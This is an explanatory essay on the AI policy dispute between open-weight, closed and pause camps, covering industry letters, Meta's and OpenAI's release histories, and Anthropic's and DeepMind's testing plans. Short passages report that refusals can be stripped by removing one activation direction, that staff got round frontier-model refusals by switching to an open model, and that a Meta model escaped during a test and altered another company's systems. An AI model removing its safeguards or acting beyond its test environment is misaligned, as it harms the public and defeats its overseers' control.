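# Open weights, closed models or a pause: the factions in AI policy and their changing alliances

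## What the open-weight, closed and pause positions are

Since 2023, companies, researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued over what should happen to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The open-weight camp wants developers to stay free to publish their models so that anyone can download and run them. The closed camp wants the strongest models to stay under their developers' control and be tested for dangerous abilities before customers get access. The pause camp wants developers to stop training more powerful models, either for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. Most of the argument has taken place in the United States, though Chinese companies have influenced it by publishing strong models of their own. Many people and firms belong to more than one camp.

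### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

An AI model of this kind is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights are close to random at the start of training. A program then repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train a model of that size, but copying the finished file takes only storage and a fast connection.

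Most people use AI models without ever handling the weights. When they type into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the text goes to computers that the company controls, where the model runs and produces an answer. The company can monitor how customers use the model, restrict them, raise the price or withdraw the service, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), an essay hostile to both sides of the industry. Someone who downloads the weights avoids all of this because the model runs on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) says that downloading provides autonomy and privacy, which access through a company's interface does not guarantee. People who have the weights can also retrain the model, including to weaken refusals that the developer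 trained into it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The ban ended on 30 June, according to Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Supporters of closed weights can correctly say that access was stopped within hours, while supporters of open weights can correctly say that customers lost a tool they relied on because of an order that had nothing to do with them.

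No such switch exists for a model whose weights are public. The developer can delete the download page and rewrite the licence, but the copies already on other people's machines go on working, and the developer has no list of who holds them. If somebody finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version and hope that people adopt it. As Axios' *AI's manifesto war* puts it, openness can place dangerous tools beyond any company's power to "monitor, restrict or recall". So the choice is lopsided: a developer who keeps weights closed today can still publish them next year, and a developer who publishes them today has used up the choice. (Closed weights can also leak or fall to thieves, after which the same holds for them.)

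### Open-weight is narrower than open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, asks for a good deal more. Its definition for AI, first issued in October 2024, starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, a developer has to release three things:

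- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete source code that trained and runs the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The list is longer because weights alone resemble a compiled program. A holder can run and patch the model but cannot see how the developer made it. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, all fail this standard. The slides list the research model OLMo among the examples of open source AI. Some critics think even the Open Source Initiative is too lenient, because it accepts a full description in place of data that a developer cannot share. Paris and colleagues report that others would rather drop the yes-or-no test and grade models by how many of their parts are public.

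"Open-weight" is a better term than "open-source" for the policy debate, because anyone with the weights can run a model without supervision, even without the training data a scientist would need to trace the source of a bias. Researchers who assess the risks of openness therefore tend to count every model with accessible weights, whatever its licence. The word "open" also associates these models with the good reputation of open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, opens with the open-source software pioneers of the 1980s. The comparison is partly right, since outsiders can inspect and adapt a published model. But while a volunteer can rebuild most open-source programs on a laptop, almost nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model, even with the full training recipe.

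### Two questions

The three camps are answering two different questions: who may hold a model's weights, and how fast frontier AI should advance. The open-weight and closed camps disagree about the first. The pause camp takes a position on the second, and its central demand doesn't specify what should happen to models that already exist. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the three camps as rival answers to a single question. Combining the two questions gives four possible positions.

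| | Let the frontier advance at full speed | Slow or stop the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may download the weights** | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Satya Nadella, Microsoft |
| **Developers keep the weights of their strongest models** | Sundar Pichai, Google (a loose fit) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |

The columns follow *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a September 2026 New York Times guide to the main players. Huang, whose company makes the chips that most AI developers use, opposes a slowdown and championed the open-weights letter. Nadella endorsed "deliberate pacing" of development while promoting an open ecosystem. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), his company shepherded the same letter. Amodei sells closed models and has called for a global slowdown. He wants mandatory safety testing and tighter limits on distillation,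 which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, but he did not support a blanket ban on open weights.

Pichai is hard to place. He favours guardrails without a slowdown, and Google keeps its main Gemini models behind its own service, but Google also signed the open-weights letter. Hardly anyone argues in public for keeping weights closed while developing models at full speed. The usual argument for closed weights is that the models are dangerous, which makes it hard to justify building them quickly. But the combination is ordinary business practice, since a company can sell access to its best model while it trains the next.

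None of the four wants a general halt, but Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, does. This puts him at the far edge of the right-hand column, though his main demands don't show which row he belongs in.

A person can take different positions on different models. The pause letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A researcher could have signed it and still published the weights of a much weaker model without contradiction, if she feared harm from strong systems and wanted benefits that weak ones could also provide. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who treats broad access as a safeguard against a few companies holding all the power, also distinguishes between models by capability. He has signalled that Meta may not release its most powerful future models.

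This middle position depends on published models being less capable than the models people fear. Kimi K3, which Axios described as a frontier-level model whose weights anyone could download, narrowed that gap. A pause would settle the question of publishing weights for any model above its limit, because no one would train such a model, but it would not affect weights already in circulation.

### Groups that cut across the camps

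Several of the loudest groups in AI politics formed around other concerns, and their members scatter across the grid.

Researchers on AI's present harms, often under the label "AI ethics", study biased hiring and policing software, surveillance, and the treatment of the workers who label training data. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, calls them reformers and sides with them. Many objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms that the industry was already causing. Some still want AI development to slow down, though not for the reason that most pause advocates give. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethics team, has spoken before the European Parliament in favour of "slow AI".

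Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good for humanity and that regulation mostly gets in the way. They may favor either open or closed models. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who campaign against AI regulation, founded the political fund Leading the Future with Greg Brockman, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Brockman is president of OpenAI, which began with a promise of openness and now sells closed models.

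National-security hawks are even harder to place. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen does not count them as a group, arguing that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and uses the phrase to promote opposite policies. Some say America should deny China advanced chips, and others say it should sell chips widely so that the world builds on American technology. Justen discloses that the journalism centre he works for takes money from a major funder of AI safety work, but the dispute over open weights supports his point. Huang says American leadership requires open models, while Amodei cites Chinese open-weight models as a reason for tighter controls on chips and distillation.

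Populists of left and right care most about jobs, children and the power of large companies. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI technology. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes sceptics who propose limits on chatbots for minors and on data-centre construction. Neither measure depends on who holds the weights. Open release could appeal to people with these worries because it takes control away from a few firms, but Truthout's essay, from the left, argues that the most powerful systems stay under the same private control whether or not weights are released.

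### Why the factions are only rough

Journalists began sorting the participants within days of the pause letter. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) listed five areas of worry: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Two weeks later, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) named four groups (safety researchers, believers in human-level AI, doomers and ethicists) and warned that they were "fairly fluid". Schneier named three. All of these guides sorted people mainly by what they feared or hoped for, and none made the release of weights a dividing line. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) included the risk from open-source models, but only as one of many disagreements that do not divide people along the same lines. It also warned that sorting people into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and destructive conflict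 more likely.

By August 2026 weights had become central to the debate. Axios arranged that summer's manifestos around whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. That puts both questions on a single line, which misrepresents cases like that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom Axios describes as trying to occupy both sides. His company signed the open-weights letter, and he said that its researchers helped shape a staff petition on slowing the frontier. Those two positions are compatible on the grid, which separates the questions. The open-weights letter is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's sale of closed models.

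The Internet Governance Project's essay, also from August, instead divides the field into a story about safety and a story about a race with China, and criticizes the big players for believing both. The grid does not resolve the tension between asking for an international slowdown, which would need China's cooperation, and trying to deny China chips. Anyone who holds both views has to explain how they fit together.

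The guides also disagree on where to put individuals. Texas Public Radio lists both Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky under effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, and Justen reports that many in his circle regard Anthropic as a hypocrite for building the technology it warns about. Shared vocabulary hides other disagreements. Gage notes in the September 2026 edition of her field guide, *The AI Factions*, that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, while the technology right sees it as a disguise for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they govern. Sorting people by the policy they ask for avoids some of these problems, because a demand to publish weights or stop training is easier to check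 than a worldview. But people also change their positions, and The New York Times put Altman and Elon Musk under a separate heading, "Shifted".

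## The case for releasing model weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Microsoft and other companies issued on 24 July 2026, contains most of the open-weight camp's arguments. But supporters of open weights have quite different reasons for their position, and some would stop well short of releasing everything.

### The arguments in the July 2026 letter

The letter's first argument is about access. A start-up, university or public agency can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. Most everyday work doesn't need the best model, so an organisation can run a small specialised model for routine jobs and save the expensive one for hard problems.

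The signatories also expect more competition among model developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a 2026 think-tank proposal, explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so hosts undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of the computing. Critics ask who will then pay to train the next frontier model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch to a cheaper model have decided that the best one isn't worth its premium. That reply is weaker when the cheaper model gained much of its ability from training on the expensive one's outputs.

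Another argument is that open weights give customers more control. They can adapt a model, keep what they learn from doing so, and avoid depending on one supplier. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says that a customer can stay on one version for as long as it likes and run the model without an internet connection. The customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 could have kept using a downloaded model.

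The security arguments are more contentious. The signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to simulate attacks and respond to them. That same month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the safeguards on frontier models blocked its staff's requests for help with analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. Closed developers could also solve this problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access, but they would have to do so before an attack began.

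The signatories add that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, and safety research supports this claim. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the American AI company Thinking Machines, lists findings that researchers could make only because they had the weights. One is that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Removing that direction largely removes the refusals. Another is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. This research showed outsiders how shallow the safeguards were and how to remove them.

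The letter's last security argument is that a few closed models create single points of failure. A breach or a hidden fault at one company could affect everyone who relies on it. This is an argument for having many different models rather than for open weights. If thousands of organisations ran copies of the same open model, they would all share its flaws, and the developer could not force them to install a corrected version.

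The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject a ban and ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a closed model, which its developer can withdraw after the first serious misuse, better than a published one. Supporters of release therefore need a way to judge dangers in advance. The signatories mention testing in their letter but don't say what result should stop a release.

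The letter asks policymakers to distinguish distillation, a common training technique, from theft. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction from closed models, not sweeping limits on the technique. They don't say how to tell legitimate distillation from unlawful extraction. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with open weights, to train its own model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed Fable model to build Kimi K3. The technique is similar in both cases, but only Moonshot had published the source model's weights.

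### Researchers and opponents of concentrated power

Academic researchers use model weights as a tool and also study the weights themselves. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models led by the researcher Nathan Lambert, calls weights and data the "core currency" of recent AI research. Its example is a popular line of work that trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. Scientists did most of this work on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because Qwen was strong at mathematics and coding and they could download it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often need more than the weights. But they may not need the newest model, since they can still use an older one to learn how refusals or biases arise. The scientific case is therefore strong for releasing good models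 with full documentation, but less clear for releasing the most capable model as soon as it exists.

A second group cares mainly about who holds power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023) that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, developed the point that July in a reply to a white paper on regulating frontier models. The white paper raised the possibility of licensing developers, and many of its contributors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

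Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may become enormously powerful. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, which can do far more and can help them build a better one. Their advantage over everyone else grows as AI becomes more powerful.

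Outsiders will then try to catch up. Some will steal the weights, some will train their own models, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million, and others will seek jobs at the companies or agencies in charge. The restriction therefore mainly excludes people who are neither rich nor unscrupulous. Howard thinks governments could stop outsiders from catching up only by policing computing power everywhere, including on personal machines. He would rather regulate what people do with AI, make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the physical equipment that an attacker would need.

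Howard's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks both that AI will be extremely powerful and that a few companies should hold it. It relies heavily on the belief that most people will use strong models to create and protect, which helps only if they can stop the few who won't. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim became harder to defend in 2026, when, according to Tech Policy Press, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Testing is a kind of use, but rules for hospitals or banks that deploy AI would not have covered this test.

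Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case about power in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026. He asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) or everyone would have it. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He thought broad access would improve cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment.

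Two weeks later Zuckerberg expanded the column into a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. The comparison works best where equal abilities cancel out, as those of two good lawyers roughly do, and less well for disease, where defenders may need months to develop a treatment. He recognises that history offers little guidance there, and says that Meta would change course if harmful examples began to emerge.

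The essay also conflates access to an AI service with access to model weights. Most of it is about personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people, which Meta could do without releasing any weights. Howard's complaint applies here too, because users would have a service while Meta kept the model. Zuckerberg offers a private mode that Meta could not see into, but this would protect users' information without giving them the weights. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, is closer to Howard. In a statement the same day, it agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was vital against a future in which "oligarchs control everything", but rejected much of the rest of his vision.

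### National leadership and commercial interest

Advocates of national leadership want American open models in particular. The ATOM Project published its case in August 2025, when the leading American and Chinese open models each had about 300 million downloads on Hugging Face and the Chinese total was growing faster. It argued that researchers and companies build on the models they can adapt. In autumn 2024, nearly half of the newly adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Meta's Llama. By the following August, Llama's share had fallen to 15 percent, while that of Alibaba's Qwen exceeded 40 percent. The project recommended that the United States fund several laboratories, each with at least 10,000 leading AI chips, because spreading the same money over many small projects would not produce a leading model.

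Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones, according to figures that the Manhattan Institute cites. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since one company can serve millions of people from a single copy. The venture capital firm a16z says that open Chinese models reached 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, but that figure comes from a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never go through it.

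Supporters of the national argument also use it to answer concerns about misuse. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* notes that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. This is a good reason not to ban an American model that is no more dangerous than a Chinese one already in circulation. But it barely applies to an American model stronger than anything yet released, which is what people who want American leadership hope to see.

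Supporters of open weights also disagree about Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute warns that several of them write less secure code depending on who the user is, and that Chinese law requires their developers to cooperate with state intelligence. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks it would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power further. Qwen adds to the competition that some supporters want from open weights, but it gives those who want American influence reason to fear it.

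Some firms do better when models are cheap. Start-ups that build applications pay less for the models they use, which benefits their investors, and companies that rent out or supply computing have more customers. Critics say that chip and cloud sellers back openness for this reason. Thinking Machines gives away the weights of Inkling and sells Tinker, a service for customising models. The argument about prices can be right even if these firms have a commercial motive, and lower prices would also help universities and small hospitals. But the firms' support depends on their commercial interests, and Meta's record since 2023 shows how quickly a company's policy can change.

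### Meta as a test of commitment

In February 2023 Meta began granting researchers access to its first Llama model case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg in June to ask whether Meta would change how it released models. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, though the licence barred some large-scale commercial use. According to Time, Meta's reasons were that openness would encourage innovation and make the models safer, because outside developers could find and fix problems. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, added that openness held the company to higher standards and helped it to hire.

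In July 2025, Zuckerberg became more guarded, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be rigorous about what it released (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It presented this as temporary and said it hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web (2026) argued that Meta really kept the model closed because it was trying to catch up with rivals and did not want to share its design with them.

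On 10 August 2026 the company returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from its larger closed model and small enough to run on a laptop. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg said that Meta could resume "some" open releases now that its new research division was up and running. He also argued that openness prevents centralisation and that America needs to lead in open models. Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the company's most advanced model on the market.

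Safety explains at most part of this record. It was a reason to release in 2023 and a reason for restraint in 2025, and by August 2026 Zuckerberg was again arguing that wide access makes people safer. Competitive weakness doesn't fully explain it either, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic both when it kept Muse Spark closed and when it released Glimmer. Meta can afford openness more easily than those companies because it depends less on selling access to models. It took $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Releasing Glimmer was weak evidence of commitment to openness, since Meta kept the stronger model that it came from. Publishing Muse Spark 1.2 would be better evidence because Meta would be giving up more.

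The August essay also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This power limits Zuckerberg's discretion if the directors use it, and it means Meta has not promised to release every model it builds.

### Releasing some models, in stages

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, supports open weights but says that releasing them indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward". The company would widen access gradually. A few defenders would first use the model through a monitored service. Vetted groups could then retrain it on the company's computers, and selected safety researchers could inspect its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supported,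 which might never be full release.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, assuming that somebody would do the same after release. These versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offered. The company concluded that the marginal risk, meaning the danger the release would add, was unlikely to be material.

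Comparing a new model with those already published is a more careful basis for release than a general appeal to openness, but each release raises the level against which the next developer measures its own model. A series of small steps could therefore add up to a large increase in danger that no single developer had to justify. Thinking Machines recognises that its approach must change as its models near the frontier, but it has not yet said what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. It also has a commercial interest in the middle of the sequence, because Tinker is the kind of hosted retraining service it recommends there.

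Thinking Machines is also looking for a way to make full release safer. Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. If developers removed those documents before training, the model might never learn the material, leaving nothing for users to unlock. Early filtering experiments reduced harmful abilities and left unrelated ones intact. But a strong enough model might still work out the missing facts, and the company treats the question as open.

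The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models, instead of relying on voluntary releases. The leading laboratories want Congress to grant this protection when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese firms. Any laboratory that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Other laboratories would not have to release anything. The schedule matters because developers hesitate to build on American models when they can't tell whether another will follow.

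Each release would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that it threatened the laboratory's other products. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist but says the range is narrow. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which finds that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. To win users from the Chinese models on those tasks, an American laboratory would therefore have to publish something close to what it was selling as its best model less than a year earlier. If independent evaluators judged that too dangerous to release, the laboratory would have met its obligations under the bargain, but developers would still be waiting for an American model to build on.

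## The case for keeping weights closed and testing before release

Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, independent evaluators could stop a company from publishing a model. The closed camp wants a similar check on every highly capable model, including those that a company only plans to sell as a service. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI abilities could help a few people cause mass harm.
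2. A developer can enforce safeguards and monitor use only while it alone holds the weights.
3. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication.
4. Developers should therefore keep dangerous models closed, and somebody should test models before release to find out which ones are dangerous.

The argument is strongest for biology. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The argument is less clear-cut for computer security, because a model that finds flaws attackers could exploit can also help defenders find and fix them. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software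 vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei offers reasoning rather than measurements here, and he says tests should settle the matter.

Both sides largely accept the second and third premises, though supporters of open weights see the developer's loss of control as a strength, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used its control over GPT-5.6, a closed model, to limit access to partners vetted by the government. It gave the public access after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

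But keeping weights closed doesn't make a model safe. The open-weights letter points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects danger from the major laboratories' future models as well as from open ones, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This is why the more careful versions of the argument include testing closed models too.

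The argument also doesn't justify closing a harmless model. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", yet Anthropic has never released one. Companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to keep all of them closed, whether or not they are dangerous. Meta withheld Muse Spark while it caught up with rivals, and if The Next Web was right about the motive, that decision had little to do with safety.

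### OpenAI from 2015 to gpt-oss

OpenAI moved from openness to closed models over several years and gave both safety and commercial reasons. It began as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents, but it did not promise to release every model (OpenAI, 2015). Its website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) reproduced the founding statement in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and that copy ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". If the copy is faithful, OpenAI attached a safety condition to this goal from the start and later removed the word "safely" from its website.

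In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote while working at OpenAI, explained that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

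Outsiders disagreed about whether this was sensible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai website, made the case for release because its author thought that side had received too little careful attention.

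OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May it published a version with 345 million weights and shared larger ones with selected partners. It published the full model about nine months after first announcing it. By then, respondents to a Cornell University survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, so the full model seemed only slightly more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

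That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months. Other developers had also released larger models by the end, which reduced the value of holding GPT-2 back. Still, the procedure was sound, because OpenAI kept the weights of the larger versions and could look for harm at each stage before deciding whether to continue.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which it began selling through its own service in 2020. It said sales would pay for research and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the model. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it returned to open weights with two models called gpt-oss, but kept its strongest models closed. A spokesperson told Axios in July 2026 that open source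 was part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but the company had not explained how that would work.

OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to sell access to its models rather than publish the weights, so its record since 2020 can't show which mattered more. Publishing gpt-oss fits either explanation, because giving away a weaker model loses fewer sales and adds less danger than giving away the best one.

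### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

The open-weights letter came out on 24 July. Google and OpenAI signed it that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, suggested that the company was using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business, Quartz reported. Amodei said in a statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

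His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act dangerously on their own. He thinks open weights from any country can make this worse. But he says a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would mainly protect companies like his from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

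Amodei therefore asked for three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale distillation of American models. Amodei says that it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.
- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment here means whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend.) He speaks favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

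He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

### Would these measures leave good open models?

Two days later Mike Masnick replied in the technology blog Techdirt (2026), under a headline accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He objected mainly to a crackdown on distillation. He argued that it adds nothing to safety, because a safety test would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, and that it only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage. He conceded that chip controls aren't aimed at a business model and that testing has legitimate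 reasons behind it.

Masnick's point about distillation doesn't account for Amodei's reason for the measure, which is to stop an authoritarian state from catching up. A test before release would do nothing about a model that the state never releases. Masnick would be right if misuse by individuals were the only danger. But Amodei doesn't say how officials should distinguish industrial-scale distillation from heavy ordinary use, or what the penalty should be. A broadly written rule could do the damage that Masnick predicts.

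The headline exaggerates the effect on American open models. Their developers could still buy chips and could still learn from published models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. It is more accurate for Chinese developers, who would lose access to both the best chips and the outputs of the best American models. Masnick says that the leading open-weight models tend to come from these developers, so people who use those models would probably get weaker ones. Amodei partly intends this, because he wants to slow China's progress whether or not its companies publish their weights.

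Testing could restrict open models more than either man says. A closed model might pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and bans customers who persist. A careful evaluator could not give an open model the same credit if users could remove its safeguards. Two equally capable models could then get different results because only one developer planned to publish the weights. A rule like this could stop the open release of the strongest models without banning open weights as a category. Amodei says testing should decide the matter and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. His position is consistent, but supporters of open weights have good reason to ask what standard the tests would use.

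Masnick also thinks Amodei ignores the experience of open-source software, where public code often lets people find and patch flaws faster. That is a fair reply on cybersecurity, but it doesn't apply to biological threats, because nobody can protect a population against a new virus the way a company patches a program.

### Two plans for testing

Amodei described a testing system in June. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws because it thought the risks were too poorly understood for good binding rules. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview and the evidence of recent months changed this. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block or reverse a release. President Trump's executive order had asked only for voluntary government access before release, according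 to Quartz (2026).

Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation funded by Wall Street that polices brokers under federal oversight. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open source. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

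| | Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The developer, plus a government agency or independent private evaluators | An industry-funded standards body working with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| **What triggers a test** | More than 10²⁵ training operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development | Scores above set thresholds on benchmarks, which the body would update regularly |
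| **Who is exempt** | Developers below the computing threshold, or below both financial ones | Any model below the benchmark thresholds, such as most from start-ups or universities |
| **What a bad result means** | The government could block or deter release | Nothing binding at first; later, no deployment in the US market |

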